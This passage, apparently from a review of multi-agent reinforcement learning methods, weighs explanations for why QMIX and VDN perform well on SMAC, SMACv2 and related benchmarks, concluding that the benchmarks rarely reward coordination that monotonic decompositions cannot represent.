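Small network size does not seem to explain QMIX's and VDN's good results, although a smaller network may need less data. QMIX's results on SMACv2 hardly changed when Baisero and colleagues enlarged its mixing network, and its results on SMAC improved when Hu and colleagues used wider networks. A more expressive decomposition also need not use a larger network, as the VDN-based version of QFIX shows.

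The monotonicity constraint itself might also help by ruling out bad solutions. Hu and colleagues tested this with RIIT and report that the constraint improved sample efficiency on SMAC and in predator-prey tasks. *Beyond Monotonicity* argues mainly for removing the constraint, but concludes that it is beneficial in most cases because QMIX performed poorly without it.

However, removing QMIX's constraint both makes the network more expressive and removes the IGM guarantee. Baisero and colleagues' experiments come closer to separating these effects. Their correcting layer lets QMIX represent more functions while preserving IGM, and it raised QMIX's returns on SMACv2 with the same training settings. The constraint may therefore be useful because it guarantees IGM, even though it limits the functions QMIX can represent. This evidence comes from QFIX's developers, so an independent replication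 would strengthen it.

Smoother targets are another possible explanation. When a method sums the agents' values, each experience changes the estimates of all joint actions that include any of the same individual actions, so noise in single experiences partly averages out. A method with separate weights for every joint action can fit that noise more closely. This explanation is plausible, particularly early in training, and would fit QMIX's fast start in some SMACv2 scenarios. But none of these ablations isolates the effect, and QPLEX's target doesn't use its joint-action weights.

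The best-supported explanation is that the benchmarks rarely reward the kind of coordination that sums and monotonic functions cannot represent. Baisero and colleagues give a similar reason for VDN's good results in Overcooked. Hu and colleagues make a related theoretical argument that QMIX works well on tasks that can be interpreted as purely cooperative.

The hunting experiments test this explanation because they change only the penalty for lone attempts. As Böhmer and colleagues raised that penalty, VDN went from success to complete failure. Ablating a method cannot test the explanation, because the cause is in the task.
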